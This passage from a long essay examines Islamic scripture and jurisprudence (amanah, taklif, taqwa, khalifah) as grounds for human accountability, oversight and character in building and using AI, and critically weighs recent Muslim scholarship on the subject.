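"The human being" in 33:72 is singular in Arabic and can refer to one man or to humankind. Most of al-Tabari's reports name Adam. In *Al-Muntakhab*, a modern commentary that surahquran.com gives in English, Adam and his "genes", apparently meaning his descendants, accept the trust, which is described as including reason, feeling and responsibility. On this reading, the trust is something like an inheritance of the whole species.

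In the next verse, however, God punishes and pardons men and women according to how they have lived. Ibn Kathir links the two verses by explaining that God will punish the guilty because Adam's children undertook these duties. The most natural reading of the two verses together is that the species received the trust and each person answers for it.

This matters because nobody in particular has to act on the sentence "humanity must be a good steward of AI." If 33:73 governs the trust, an executive who releases a system against his engineers' warnings will have to answer for it personally, and so will an engineer who kept quiet. The verse refers to men and women, and a company will not stand before God, so neither of them can leave the matter with their employer. When four hundred people have each made a small contribution to a harmful product, 33:73 implies that God will judge each of them,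 but the verses give no rule by which a court could divide liability for the damage.

### Does the verse praise or warn?

An unsigned essay on islam.wiki argues that the verse is a warning. It notes that the owner can take a trust back, and concludes that humans "took on something enormous" to which they are not equal by nature. Many of the early reports support this reading. In the account of Qatadah, an early commentator, God asks the human being whether he will carry the trust and give it its due. He says yes to both, and God calls him unjust towards it and ignorant of what it requires. The speed of Adam's fall in the other reports also supports this reading.

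Read this way, 33:72 supports restraint in making powerful things. The heavens and the mountains are far bigger and stronger than any human, yet they declined the trust because they doubted that they could keep its terms, and declining was not a sin. A company that can build a very capable system but does not know how to control it should also ask, before it starts, whether it can keep the terms of such a trust, and "no" is a respectable answer.

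Shah Wali Allah read the closing words differently. He argued that only a being capable of justice can be unjust, and only a being capable of knowledge can be ignorant. A stone is neither unjust nor ignorant, and angels have no injustice or ignorance to overcome. So the two adjectives explain why the human being was fit for the trust. *Explanation of the Divine Trust* also finds a praiseworthy sense in them, as the basis from which justice and knowledge spread, though it allows that they keep some blame on another analysis.

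This gives writers on AI grounds for confidence. If God chose a creature that starts out ignorant and can learn, then it is normal for people not to understand a technology yet, and that is no reason to leave it alone. People should build carefully, find out what goes wrong and correct it. Iqbal goes further, holding that a life without risk would not involve the trust at all.

Reading the adjectives as a warning has the better support. Shah Wali Allah explains why they come right after the bearing of the trust, but not why God uses such strong forms of them, and the early reports mostly take them as criticism. Still, the warning is far from a prohibition on inventing things, because humans already have the trust and cannot hand it back by refusing to invent. The passage also ends with God's forgiveness, which al-Tabari explains as His bringing believers back to obedience until they fulfil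 what He has entrusted to them.

One of al-Tabari's reports combines the two attitudes. According to the early commentator Ibn Zayd, the heavens told God that they were already subject to His command and wanted neither reward nor punishment. Adam accepted the trust, and God promised to help him. He would give Adam's eyes a cover to lower when Adam feared looking at something forbidden, and his tongue a door with a lock. God encourages Adam, but the help He offers consists of ways for Adam to stop himself. A Muslim developer who takes confidence from the verse would have reason to build a way to stop an AI system along with the system itself.

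## The case that judgment cannot be handed to a machine

Many Muslim writers on AI hold that a person can get a machine's help with a serious decision but cannot make the machine accountable for it. Their argument relies on verses about the Last Judgment and on the theory of taklif, so it does not depend on whether khalifah in 2:30 means "successor" or "deputy". It also fits the most common reading of 33:72, which takes the trust to mean religious duties. *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Responsibility* (Razzaq and Razzaq, 2026) says that moral agency, intention and accountability "cannot be delegated to machines" without undermining responsibility and human dignity.

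### The proof texts

In 6:164 God says that no soul will bear another's burden. According to *Tafsir Maarif ul Quran*, a twentieth-century Pakistani commentary, the verse answered Muhammad's opponents in Mecca, among them al-Walid ibn al-Mughira, who urged the Muslims to return to their old religion and promised to carry all their sins for them. *Tafsir Ibn Kathir* applies the verse to the Day of Resurrection, when God will repay souls only for their own deeds. Early Muslims treated it as a general principle. Aisha, the Prophet's widow, cited it against a report that God punishes a dead believer because his family weeps for him.

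The Meccan offer makes the verse more relevant to AI, because even al-Walid and his friends, adults who understood what they were proposing, could not take over anyone's sins. A machine cannot even offer to do so. When a hospital manager explains a bad decision by saying that the system made it, he is claiming the kind of transfer that God ruled out in Mecca.

The same verse limits what anyone can blame on a developer. If a man uses a chatbot to defraud his neighbour, the fraud is his burden. The developer answers for her own part, for example, if she ignored warnings that customers were using the product this way.

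God repeats the sentence about burdens in 17:15 and adds that He does not punish people until He has sent them a messenger, as the translations in Quran4Ever's *Surah Al-Isra Ayat 15 Tafsir* show. This matches the condition that the command must have reached a mukallaf. But that condition is about knowing God's commands, and a developer who doesn't know how her own product behaves lacks a different kind of knowledge.

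Verse 17:36 is closer to her case. In it, God tells people not to follow what they have no knowledge of, and warns that they will answer for their hearing, their sight and their hearts. In the Quran the heart is where a person understands, so God will ask how people reached their judgments as well as what they did. If an official refuses an asylum claim because a computer gave it a high risk score, and he does not know what the score measures, he has followed something he has no knowledge of, even if the refusal happens to be correct.

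AbuTaleb and colleagues open their discussion of liability with Qur'an 74:38, "Every soul is held in pledge for what it has earned". A pledge is something a borrower leaves with a lender as security for a debt. In this verse the soul itself is the security, so the debtor cannot send a substitute.

They pair this verse with the hadith "Every one of you is a shepherd", which is very well attested. Both al-Bukhari (numbers 893 and 7138) and Muslim (number 1829) include it. It comes from Abdullah ibn Umar, a Companion and the son of the second caliph. Al-Tirmidhi, who compiled another major Sunni collection, graded Ibn Umar's report *hasan sahih*, "good and sound", but thought that the versions attributed to two other Companions, Anas and Abu Musa, were not reliably preserved (CCI Study App, *Jami` at-Tirmidhi, Hadith 1705*).

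In *Sahih al-Bukhari 7138*, the Prophet goes on to give the examples of a ruler with his subjects, a man with his household, a woman with her husband's home and children, and a slave with his master's property. The slave is perhaps the most useful example for AI, because he must answer for property that he doesn't own and probably never asked to look after. An engineer has far more freedom than a slave, so she can hardly excuse herself by saying the model belongs to her employer.

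The version in The House of Islam's *Sahih al-Bukhari* extends the responsibility to "the things under your care". In the accompanying story, Ruzayq ibn Hukaym, the governor of Ayla on the Red Sea, was working on his land when he wrote to the scholar Ibn Shihab to ask whether he should lead the Friday prayer. Ibn Shihab told him to lead it and quoted the hadith. Writers on AI now do roughly the same thing when they use a general saying to tell people in authority that a particular duty is theirs. Ibn Shihab's task was easier because leading that prayer was already a recognised duty of governors, while there is no settled list of duties for the head of an AI company.

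In the Arabic, Muslim's version ends by repeating the word for "flock". One English translation, on Hadith Unlocked, has "trust" instead, so the line reads that everyone "shall be questioned with regard to his trust". The apparent link to the amanah of 33:72 comes from this translation, so an author who wants to connect the two texts has to argue for it.

### Why the machine cannot answer

These texts are about people. The argument can exclude machines only if it also relies on the conditions for being a mukallaf, especially the link al-Ghazali drew between obedience, intention and understanding.

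*Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam* (Ashaari, Mohd Subri and colleagues, 2026) shows how widely jurists now apply these conditions to AI. It reviews 33 papers that scholars presented in Doha in May 2025 to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists that belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. Most of the scholars refused to treat AI as a legal subject. Islamic law distinguishes the capacity to have rights and duties, which people possess even when they can't act on them, from the capacity to perform acts that count in law. Ashaari and colleagues argue that AI lacks the second capacity because it has no self-awareness, intention or consent. They also argue that AI can't have the standing that jurists give to a company, because a company has human beings who represent it.

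The International Islamic Fiqh Academy itself went less far. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits AI on six conditions and recommends a study of whether to grant it legal personality, so the jurists have not settled that question collectively. Granting AI that status would weaken the argument less than it might seem, because a company can own property and pay damages without ever standing before God, and an AI system with the same status still wouldn't be a mukallaf.

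A system that doesn't understand commands cannot intend to obey or disobey them, so it has no burden of its own. By Qur'an 6:164, it cannot take on anyone else's either. A person who hands it a task therefore remains answerable for everything she was answerable for before.

This conclusion is weaker than the claim that some decisions must stay with people. Someone could accept every step of the argument, let software choose which patients receive transplants, and say that he will answer to God for the results. To show that he was wrong to let the software choose, his critics need another premise, and most of them base it on niyyah (intention).

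Razzaq and Razzaq use this argument against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Islamic rules of war require fighters to spare non-combatants, use proportionate force and act with a right intention. They argue that a weapon has no intentions, so when it selects whom to kill, the killing fails to meet one of the conditions for being lawful. They add that present systems cannot reliably distinguish fighters from civilians. Better sensors could resolve the second objection but not the first, because a more accurate weapon would still have no intentions.

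The argument from intention is strong against a weapon that searches for targets over a wide area for several hours. The commander who releases it doesn't know whom it will kill, so it is hard to say that he intended any particular death. A defender of such weapons might reply that an arrow has no intention either, and that the shooter's intention is enough, but an archer has picked out the man he shoots. The argument is much weaker against a missile that steers itself towards a target an officer has already chosen.

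The same reasoning covers other acts whose rightness depends on why someone does them. It doesn't obviously cover acts that people judge mainly by their results, such as reading an X-ray, where a radiologist with bad motives can still find a tumour.

### The Yaqeen Institute paper

AbuTaleb and four co-authors, including a computer scientist and several religious scholars, published the fullest version of the argument in June 2026. They worry about repeating the history of social media. They write that Muslim scholars mostly responded to it after people had formed their habits, and then tried to reduce the harm without asking whether the products should have taken that form.

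They also discuss Section 230, a 1996 American law that shields online platforms from liability for most of what users post. A company that cannot be sued under this law may still have done wrong. They do not expect companies to restrain themselves, and they cite the AI developer Anthropic's retreat from its earlier safety commitments as a sign that competition weakens such restraint.

Their general method is *fiqh al-muwazanat*, the jurisprudence of balancing, which scholars use to weigh competing benefits, competing harms, or benefits against harms. The model for weighing benefits against harms is 2:219, where God says that wine and gambling hold some benefit for people but a greater sin. Balancing applies only where no clear prohibition settles the matter, and preventing harm normally comes before securing a benefit. They test the method on fatwas and conclude that scholars may use AI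 for research but that no system should issue a fatwa on its own.

Scholars have to establish what kind of thing AI is before they weigh anything, and AbuTaleb and colleagues decide that it is a tool. Islamic law distinguishes the direct causer of a harm from the indirect initiator. If one man digs a pit in a road and another pushes a traveller into it, the man who pushed is the direct causer and the man who dug is the indirect initiator. On their account, an AI system can never be either, because it is not a mukallaf, a person accountable under the law. A jurist investigating an accident with a driverless car therefore has to look for responsibility among the people who designed, released and used it.

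AbuTaleb and colleagues reject the comparison of AI systems to children and animals, using the examples of a small child who breaks something in a shop and a trained dog that causes harm by accident. The comparison is appealing because AI systems also do things that nobody told them to do, and Islamic law already makes guardians and owners pay for damage of that kind.

A developer can set a threshold of certainty below which an AI system will refuse to act, add layers of checking, or require a person's approval. A child's guardian or a dog's owner didn't design the child or the dog and can't build in such limits, so either can pay for the damage without being morally guilty. A developer who releases a system without these limits may be guilty as well as liable if it causes foreseeable harm, because she chose to release it that way.

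This is a good argument against the comparison, but it depends on how far developers can control their systems. Earlier in the same paper, AbuTaleb and colleagues list traits that might call for new legal treatment, including outputs that a system's programmer "neither intended nor could foresee" and learning that changes the system's behaviour. They also describe large language models as black boxes that even their makers cannot fully explain. Given these descriptions, the paper's claim that AI systems are nothing more than programmable tools is a little surprising.

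Their best defence is to focus on the decision to release the system. A developer who cannot predict what her system will do knows that she cannot, and she is the one who decides to put it into a hospital anyway. This argument covers many cases, but it leaves open who is responsible for harm that no careful person could have expected. Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap.

The most original part of the paper answers another objection. Critics say that teachers and culture "program" a human scholar too, so it is arbitrary to trust his rulings and not a machine's. AbuTaleb and colleagues do not accept the materialism behind this objection, but their reply works even if training a scholar is like training a model. A scholar forms an intention, and he can explain the reasoning that led to his ruling and be held to it by others. He is also personally liable for the ruling before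 God and the community. They conclude that independent legal reasoning presupposes "accountable authorship", and that this claim does not need a theory of what thinking is made of.

Accountable authorship is a better basis for the argument than the usual appeal to the soul. Wan Ismail and Abdelaziz, for instance, contrast machine computation with a human identity made up of intellect, heart, soul, self and an inborn disposition. A reader who doubts that picture has no reason to accept conclusions drawn from it. But even a sceptic can recognise accountable authorship in ordinary institutions. When an engineer signs the drawings for a bridge, for example, investigators know whom to question if it collapses.

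The reply still depends partly on theories of mind. Forming an intention is a mental act, and a critic may ask how anyone knows that a model forms none. The difference in giving reasons might also disappear, since a future system could explain itself better than many scholars do. Liability is the strongest of the three differences, because being articulate does not make anyone liable before God. On the classical account, God addresses only those who can understand that He is commanding them. Whether an artificial being could ever meet that condition is a separate dispute.

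### A probability of life

The question of who is accountable for a judgment is especially pressing when the judgment is whether a patient is dead. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (Ahmad, 2026) discusses systems that analyse brain signals for traces of awareness in people who show none at the bedside. Studies it cites have found hidden awareness in up to 14 to 25 per cent of patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness, formerly called a vegetative state. These patients are not brain-dead, but researchers are increasingly considering similar tools for confirming brain death.

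Ahmad imagines a system that gives an 87 per cent probability that a patient has irreversibly lost integrated brain function and a 13 per cent probability that some activity remains. He covers only Sunni jurists, who grade evidence from certainty down through strong probability and doubt to conjecture. They require clear proof to certify a death, and where doubt about a life persists, they require the more protective conclusion. Ahmad places the machine's score above doubt but below clear proof.

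The machine's number therefore makes the doctor's position harder, because she now has more to answer for. Without it, she might have dealt with a vague unease through her professional judgment. With 13 per cent in the patient's record, somebody has to justify setting it aside, and no existing legal doctrine sets out how to do that.

Ahmad states the general rule when discussing programs that predict what an unconscious patient would have wanted. He writes that Islamic ethics requires every morally significant act to be traceable to a mukallaf, and that an algorithm's recommendation obscures this connection without replacing it. He cites his own earlier paper for this, but no classical text. The proof texts do support a similar claim, since an act needs an agent and only a mukallaf can sin or obey. But they don't establish that every harm comes from a mukallaf's act, and a flood, for example,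 may kill people without anyone being to blame.

Defenders of these programs reply that relatives guess patients' wishes hardly better than chance. If a program guesses better, insisting on a human may lead to more mistakes. Ahmad answers that a Muslim guardian's job is to ask what the law requires and what would serve the patient's welfare, not to guess the patient's wishes. The physician has an amanah of her own, independent of what the family prefers, and hard cases also need a jurist. So even an accurate prediction of the patient's wishes would not answer the questions these people have to decide.

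That is right about the guardian's final decision, but what a patient would have wanted surely matters to the patient's welfare, so the guardian could treat the prediction as one piece of evidence. The precedent Ahmad cites suggests this too. In 2002 the Muslim World League's council of jurists in Mecca accepted that DNA tests give certain or nearly certain results, yet ruled that they should support, not replace, the established ways of proving paternity.

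### Which kinds of oversight follow

These papers call for many safeguards and often present them together as Islamic requirements. Some follow from the proof texts and the theory of taklif, but others depend on different principles or on practical judgment.

| Demand | Who makes it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| People remain responsible for what a system does | AbuTaleb and colleagues, Ahmad, Razzaq and Razzaq, Ashaari and colleagues | The premises directly |
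| Whoever uses an output must verify it | AbuTaleb and colleagues | The premises, through 17:36 |
| A person decides whom to kill in war | Razzaq and Razzaq | The premises, if lawful killing requires intention |
| Human approval and built-in limits | AbuTaleb and colleagues, Razzaq and Razzaq | Added: a prudent way to carry the responsibility |
| Systems that people can explain | Ahmad, Razzaq and Razzaq | Added: rules of evidence and fair procedure |
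| Audits for bias and consultation with those affected | Razzaq and Razzaq | Added: justice and consultation |
| Review committees that include religious scholars | AbuTaleb and colleagues, Razzaq and Razzaq | Added: practical judgment |

Verification has better support than its minor place in most lists suggests. AbuTaleb and colleagues say that the burden of proof falls on the person who uses a machine's output, and they cite 49:6, where God tells believers to check news that an unreliable person brings. Verse 17:36 supports verification at least as well, because it makes people answerable for what they accept as true.

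The demand for explainable systems is harder to derive. Ahmad argues that an Islamic court cannot adjudicate a decision that nobody can explain. This may well be true, but it is a point about court procedure. Doctors have often prescribed drugs before anyone knew how they worked, and could answer for doing so by showing that the drugs had been safe in trials. Razzaq and Razzaq cite 2:245–252 for the requirement of clear evidence, but most of that passage tells the story of Saul and Goliath. Verse 2:282, on writing down debts and calling witnesses, would support that requirement better.

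Record-keeping raises a similar problem. Razzaq and Razzaq want technological decisions to remain traceable to human agents so that those agents can be held accountable before God and society. God knows who did what without a record, so the case for keeping one depends on what people owe each other in this life, where judges, patients and regulators need it.

The premises give a person who will have to answer for a system an excellent reason to keep control of it, but they don't require that control to take the form of human approval. A clerk who approves four hundred recommendations an hour is formally in control but has judged almost nothing. Under Qur'an 17:36 he would still have to answer for each approval, and under the shepherd hadith the manager who set the pace would have to answer for setting it. The Academy's six conditions do not mention human approval. They require a lawful purpose,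 benefit without harm, respect for religions, protection of information and rights, no threat to security, and honesty, documentation and transparency in use.

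## The case that trust must form character before rules

Some Muslim writers conclude that more rules won't help much when a clerk approves four hundred recommendations an hour. As Rehman and Khalid write about human oversight, "Presence is not the same as responsibility." These writers think the clerk needs to care whether the recommendations are right, and that people learn to care by knowing that they hold a trust and will answer to God for it.

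These writers would keep audits and laws, but they argue that every audit depends on auditors and engineers who are honest when nobody is looking, and that an audit cannot make people honest.

### Taha Abderrahmane on ethics without religion

The most ambitious theory of this kind is the trusteeship paradigm of the Moroccan philosopher Taha Abderrahmane (born 1944). Hashas and al-Khatib explain in *Islamic Ethics and the Trusteeship Paradigm* (2020), a collection of essays on his work, that Taha is his family name. English-language authors often treat Abderrahmane as the surname instead.

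Hashas and al-Khatib also note that the classical commentators never tried to build a theory of ethics from the Quran. The nineteenth-century reformers concentrated on reason, and arguments for reading the Quran as a philosophical and ethical text appeared mainly from the mid-twentieth century onward. Taha's paradigm is therefore a modern theory built from Quranic verses.

Taha argues that morality makes someone human. Philosophers have usually said that reason does, but he objects that people can use reason well or badly. He distinguishes three levels of reason: abstract, guided and supported. An engineer with only abstract reason can calculate how to keep teenagers on an app for another hour, but not whether she should. With guided reason, she takes her aims from revelation, so she knows that exploiting teenagers is wrong. She may still give in when her bonus depends on it, or keep to the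 letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Supported reason comes from long spiritual practice, which enables her to live by what she knows.

On this account, the philosophical reason for putting character first is that a rule can specify what the engineer should aim for but cannot give her the strength to pursue it.

Taha objects that modern philosophers cut ethics off from religion and kept what suited them. He argues that Kant, for example, kept the outline of religious ethics but replaced God's will with human will and faith with reason. For Taha, such an ethics still makes demands but has lost the relationship that gave people a reason to meet them.

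A secular reader can accept this history and still reject the conclusion. People continued to keep contracts after they stopped swearing by their gods to honor them, so a moral practice can outlive its first justification. Taha needs to show that ethics weakens without religion, not only that an idea has a religious origin.

### From owning to being entrusted

Taha bases his alternative on two covenants between God and human beings. One is the covenant of witnessing, which he finds in 7:172. There God brings Adam's descendants out of their ancestors' loins and asks them, "Am I not your Lord?" They answer that He is, and God says that they cannot claim on the Day of Resurrection that they were unaware. In Taha's reading, everyone is born with some trace of this acknowledgement, and conscience draws on it.

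The covenant of trust is found in Qur'an 33:72. Taha treats the human acceptance of the trust as a free choice. Some classical commentators would disagree, because they read the offer of the trust as a figure of speech. A person knows from the covenant of witnessing that the world belongs to God, and from the covenant of trust that whatever she holds, including her own body and talents, belongs to Him.

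A company that owns a set of medical records may do what it likes with them unless somebody can point to a law against it. If it holds them in trust, it has to show that each use falls within the terms on which it received them, so the burden of proof moves from the patient to the company even if no law has changed.

Taha thinks people easily go back to seeing themselves as owners. They attribute things to themselves ("my work", "my invention"), and then want to be masters of other people too. Since a person can obey every regulation and still think like an owner, he holds that only *tazkiya*, the purification of the self through worship and spiritual discipline, addresses the cause. This part of his thought draws heavily on Sufism, Islam's mystical tradition.

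Wael Hallaq's *Reforming Modernity* (2019), the first book-length introduction to Taha's ethics for Western readers, presents him as rejecting nationalism, Marxism, liberalism, secularism and political Islamism and offering a new idea of the human being instead. That ambition is attractive but hard to put into practice, because a regulator who has to decide this year whether a hospital may use a diagnostic system can't wait for the people who run the hospital to live up to that idea.

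The paradigm has already produced some applied work. The essays that Hashas and al-Khatib edited, which grew out of an October 2018 seminar in Doha, include chapters on the environment, euthanasia, the modern family and the media, but none on AI.

### Three covenants for AI

*Islamic Ethics and AI* (2025), by Fatima Ali, Karim Bouzoubaa, Frank Gelli, Boumediene Hamzi and Suhair Khan, extends Taha's theory to AI. Hamzi is a member of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and studied Islamic philosophy, according to Islamic College's *New papers on Islam and AI by Boumediene Hamzi*.

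Ali and her co-authors say that Western approaches, such as the philosopher Luciano Floridi's information ethics, emphasise transparency and sound procedure but often lack a spiritual foundation. They also criticise most Muslim writers on AI for relying on legal maxims and on the *maqasid*, the purposes that jurists find behind Islamic law, such as protecting life and property. Scholars developed these tools to solve legal problems. Ali and her co-authors think the tools work poorly for new technologies and that Muslims need a philosophy of ethics, which the paper takes from Taha.

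The framework includes three covenants: an ontological covenant of responsibility towards God, an epistemological covenant of responsibility towards knowledge, and an existential covenant of responsibility towards creation. Its proponents say it also supports practical strategies for governing AI.

Amaliah's *Muslims and the Machine* (2026), an essay for a general Muslim readership, turns the covenants into daily habits. Its author once withdrew from an event because the organisers' AI-generated poster gave her someone else's face. She discusses chatbots that invent hadith under the epistemological covenant. A chatbot's answer comes with no chain of transmission, so she tells readers to check anything it produces about Islam with scholars and texts before they repeat it. She also treats data as a trust. A woman who pastes a friend's messages into a chatbot to ask how to reply has given the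 friend's private affairs to a company without permission. She discusses the water that data centres use under the existential covenant.

A company could adopt similar duties by recording where each part of its training data came from, as hadith scholars did with reports, and by refusing data that people shared for another purpose. These steps are useful, but a company could take them for purely legal reasons. The covenant would matter when no law applies or enforcement is weak.

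The covenants only partly match Taha's. The ontological covenant is close to his covenant of witnessing, since both are about acknowledging God, and the existential covenant is close to his covenant of trust. The epistemological covenant has no clear counterpart in either verse. Amaliah cites 2:42, in which God forbids mixing truth with falsehood, but 3:187 might be a better text. There, God takes a pledge from those who received scripture that they will make it known and not hide it.

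Taha's own three principles are witnessing, trust and purification. None of the three covenants for AI corresponds to purification, the principle that does most to form character. It is safer to treat these covenants as an adaptation by Ali and colleagues, although Amaliah attributes the epistemological and existential ones directly to Taha. "Ontological", "epistemological" and "existential" name areas of responsibility, whereas Taha's covenants are promises between two parties.

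The claim that philosophy serves Muslims better than jurisprudence also needs qualifying. Amaliah says that Ali and colleagues open their paper with research showing that language models kept associating Muslims with violence even after attempts to remove the bias. They conclude that people need to change their whole worldview. The research shows that the technical repairs were inadequate, but not that developers with a different worldview would have made better ones. And if a man loses his job because of a biased system, he needs the rules jurists have about who owes him compensation, since a covenant with God does not supply them.

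### Al-Ghazali for managers

Serevan, writing in *AI and Ethics* in 2025, has the more modest aim than Taha of improving leaders in the organisations that build and use AI. Serevan takes the model from al-Ghazali, the jurist who tied obedience to intention and understanding. In Serevan's account, al-Ghazali saw amanah as a trust from God that covers a person's integrity and the effects of her actions on others. For a leader, this means sincerity, justice and *muhasabah*, the practice of calling oneself to account.

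Serevan proposes a causal chain in which a leader who has amanah leads ethically, her policies and oversight make the organisation's AI fairer and more transparent, and users, developers and regulators then come to trust it. Serevan takes the middle of the chain from management research, where scholars describe ethical leaders as role models whose conduct their staff copy. Serevan means the proposal to strengthen frameworks such as the EU's AI Act, which set rules for an organisation but give its staff little inner reason to follow them.

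Serevan's link to al-Ghazali is rather weak. Serevan cites his main work, *The Revival of the Religious Sciences*, which runs to forty books, without giving a chapter or page. Serevan also cites Qur'an 33:72 for the idea that betraying a trust is like being unfaithful to God, but that idea is in 8:27. To support the claim that leaders who practise amanah build trust, Serevan cites a book on Arab nationalism by a twentieth-century author also called al-Ghazali.

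Serevan's suggestion that amanah can give a firm "a competitive advantage" is harder to reconcile with the medieval al-Ghazali, who devoted part of the *Revival* to ostentation, the vice of doing good so that people will see it. A chief executive who cultivates trustworthiness because it is profitable has a reason to stop when it no longer is. The advantage could be a welcome side effect, but al-Ghazali would not have accepted it as the motive.

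The University of Malaya study *Reconstructing Artificial Intelligence Ethics through Qur’anic Values of Ihsan and Amanah* works from the Quran alone. Its themes for amanah include the prohibition of betrayal and trustworthiness as a mark of the faithful. It finds four themes for *ihsan* (excellence in conduct). One concerns social and legal matters, and the other three concern a person's relationship with God: ihsan as a trait of those conscious of Him, as something He commands and loves, and as something He rewards. This emphasis on what a person is like before God gives some textual support to the character-first view. The framework is only initial, though, and sorting verses by theme doesn't settle what a company should do when two of the values conflict.

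### Conscience as an inner authority

Rehman and Khalid give the most direct argument against relying on external governance. Regulators who can make a company disclose its test results still can't make its engineers sincere, and a company can comply with every requirement while its staff look for ways around them. Rehman and Khalid accept that regulation is indispensable and claim only that it is insufficient.

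They find the missing element in *taqwa*, a Quranic word whose root means guarding or shielding. They define it as a trained awareness of God that governs a person in private as well as in public. Their best example is fasting, which God prescribes in 2:183 so that believers may attain taqwa. Anyone who is fasting could eat in secret, so someone who refrains day after day is learning to obey without an inspector. They also cite a hadith that defines ihsan as worshipping God as though you see Him, knowing that He sees you even if you do not see Him.

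An engineer often has the same opportunity to cheat. Suppose she gets a bad result on a safety test and could rerun it until the system passes. An auditor who sees only the final report would not notice, but an engineer with taqwa records the failure.

The example of fasting also complicates the idea that character comes before rules, because believers form the character by keeping exact rules about what breaks the fast and when it begins and ends. Rehman and Khalid seem to accept this, since they say that disciplined acts produce taqwa and that abstract instruction alone is not enough. If so, a well-designed rule at work might also form character. A company could require each engineer to write down every week what she doesn't understand about her system, as a workplace version of muhasabah.

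Rehman and Khalid's practical test is to distinguish assistance from substitution. A program assists a judge if it organises the evidence, and substitutes for her if she stops weighing it herself. They want the person who oversees a system to remain independent enough to refuse a result that is efficient but wrong. Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, similarly moves the discussion of AI from minds to hearts.

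The paper's use of modern philosophy is less careful. It attributes the idea of the human being as a bearer of trust to a "Taha Hashas", apparently merging Taha with Mohammed Hashas, who writes about him. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's argument from the Quran and hadith, but the paper adds little to Taha's theory.

### Good people and bad incentives

The public cannot check a company's claim that its leaders have amanah, because nobody can inspect a conscience. A dishonest company would make the same claim, and even sincere people deceive themselves about their motives.

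Rehman and Khalid regard this as perhaps the most serious objection to their view. They reply that classical Muslim moralists began from the same worry. Writers such as al-Muhasibi (died 857) thought the self was unreliable and had to be trained through worship, the guidance of revelation and self-examination, which al-Muhasibi made the centre of moral reform. Taqwa in this sense involves such training, so it is very different from a feeling of being right.

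This answers the charge that they trust raw instinct, but outsiders still cannot see whether the training worked. The stronger answer is that they never proposed to do without outside checks. Serevan likewise recommends audit trails, explainable systems and accountability mechanisms alongside amanah.

The Quran supports combining character and rules. In 4:6 God tells guardians who hold an orphan's property to call witnesses when they hand it over, and adds that He is sufficient to take account. The guardian is a trustee who knows that God is watching, yet he still needs witnesses. Rehman and Khalid also quote the caliph Umar (died 644), who reportedly said, "Take account of yourselves before you are taken to account." According to early Muslim historians, Umar listed his governors' wealth when he appointed them and confiscated part of any suspicious increase, so he evidently did not leave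 the accounting to their consciences.

Incentives are a harder problem, because good people often do harm when their situation pushes them towards it. In an experiment reported in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent forty students at a Christian seminary past a man slumped in a doorway and groaning. Of those who believed they had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who believed they were late. Some were on their way to give a talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan. The students' religious outlook, which the researchers measured with questionnaires, did not predict who stopped.

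This was one small study of Christians, so it can't settle what years of Islamic discipline would do. Taha could reply that the students had guided reason without supported reason, meaning that they knew what was right but had not yet become people who do it under pressure. The reply is fair only if someone can identify people with supported reason in advance. Otherwise, a defender of Taha could explain away every failure by calling the person's training incomplete.

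Staff at an AI company face far more pressure than a student who is late for a talk. If a conscientious manager delays a release, a rival may take the customers, and her board may replace her with someone less scrupulous. Rehman and Khalid consider the objection that competition moves too fast for heavy moral requirements. They answer that speed and benefit alone cannot make a technology legitimate, and that people have often gained technical power before they were morally ready for it. Their answer is a good reason to slow down, but it doesn't explain how the manager could do so and keep her job.

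Hallaq, a sympathetic interpreter of Taha, gives a reason to doubt that character is enough. In *The Impossible State* (2013), he argues that the structure of the modern state conflicts with the moral aims of Islamic government, so devout officials could not make such a state Islamic. The same reasoning could apply to a company whose investors expect rapid growth. Amaliah seems to recognise the problem, since it goes beyond personal habits to support workers who refuse military contracts and communities that oppose data centres. A company can dismiss one engineer who refuses much more easily than it can replace a whole team.

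None of these authors has shown that the proposals make AI systems safer or fairer. Serevan acknowledges that the article lacks empirical evidence and suggests gathering it through interviews, surveys and case studies. Rehman and Khalid offer a normative argument, and the University of Malaya study interprets verses. Ali and colleagues say they demonstrate that their framework can be applied in practice, but this would not show that applying it changes what people build.

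Researchers could test at least part of the claim. Serevan's sources include a 2007 Malaysian doctoral thesis on taqwa, trust and the effectiveness of business leaders, so the general question is not new. They could ask several companies to introduce weekly muhasabah for some of their engineering teams, then count how often each team reported a failed safety test that it could have hidden. If the teams that practised muhasabah reported no more of these failures than the others, the result would cast doubt on the first step in Serevan's causal chain.

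## Vicegerents as builders or as caretakers of the earth

A developer of good character still needs to know what God wants her to do with the powers He has entrusted to her. Modern Muslim writers who take khalifah to mean God's deputy mostly give one of two answers. Builders think He wants people to settle and develop the earth, while caretakers think He wants them to look after it. Nearly all builders condemn pollution and nearly all caretakers accept farming, so the main difference is that builders want a reason for leaving land or a resource unused, and caretakers want a reason for disturbing it.

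### The duty to build

Those who see vicegerents as builders rely on Quran 11:61, in which the prophet Salih tells the people of Thamud that God produced them from the earth and *ista'marakum* in it. The verb is related to *imarah*, the settling, building and developing of the earth. It can mean that God settled Thamud in their land, or that He asked them to build it up. The jurist al-Jassas (died 981) preferred the second meaning and inferred a duty to develop the earth through farming, planting and construction.

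Classical law rewarded such work. In a well-known hadith, the Prophet grants dead land to whoever revives it, for example by bringing water to it. The jurists added that a person who merely fenced off a plot lost his claim if he left it unused for three years, and that nobody could claim land that a nearby village needed for grazing or firewood.

Neither 11:61 nor this law presents the builder as God's deputy. Muhammad Abduh and Rashid Rida combined the two roles in *Tafsir al-Manar*, the Quran commentary that grew out of Abduh's lectures in Cairo around 1900. Explaining 2:30, they describe humans as having no fixed limit to their abilities, desires, knowledge or work. Individuals are weak, they write, but together people have made barren land fertile and turned ruins into settled country. People have also bred new plants, such as the mandarin Egyptians call Yusuf Effendi, which Abduh and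 Rida say God created by human hands.

On this view God creates through the inventor, so an invention does not compete with His creation. A Muslim engineer could say the same about an AI model. But a new citrus fruit harms nobody, so the example doesn't show how a deputy should handle an invention that could do harm.

In *Vicegerency in Islamic Thought and Scripture*, Lazhar sorts modern accounts of the deputy's role into six kinds. The most common describes the role as building and using the earth. The others include worship, carrying out God's commands, answering for one's free choices and showing God's attributes in one's conduct.

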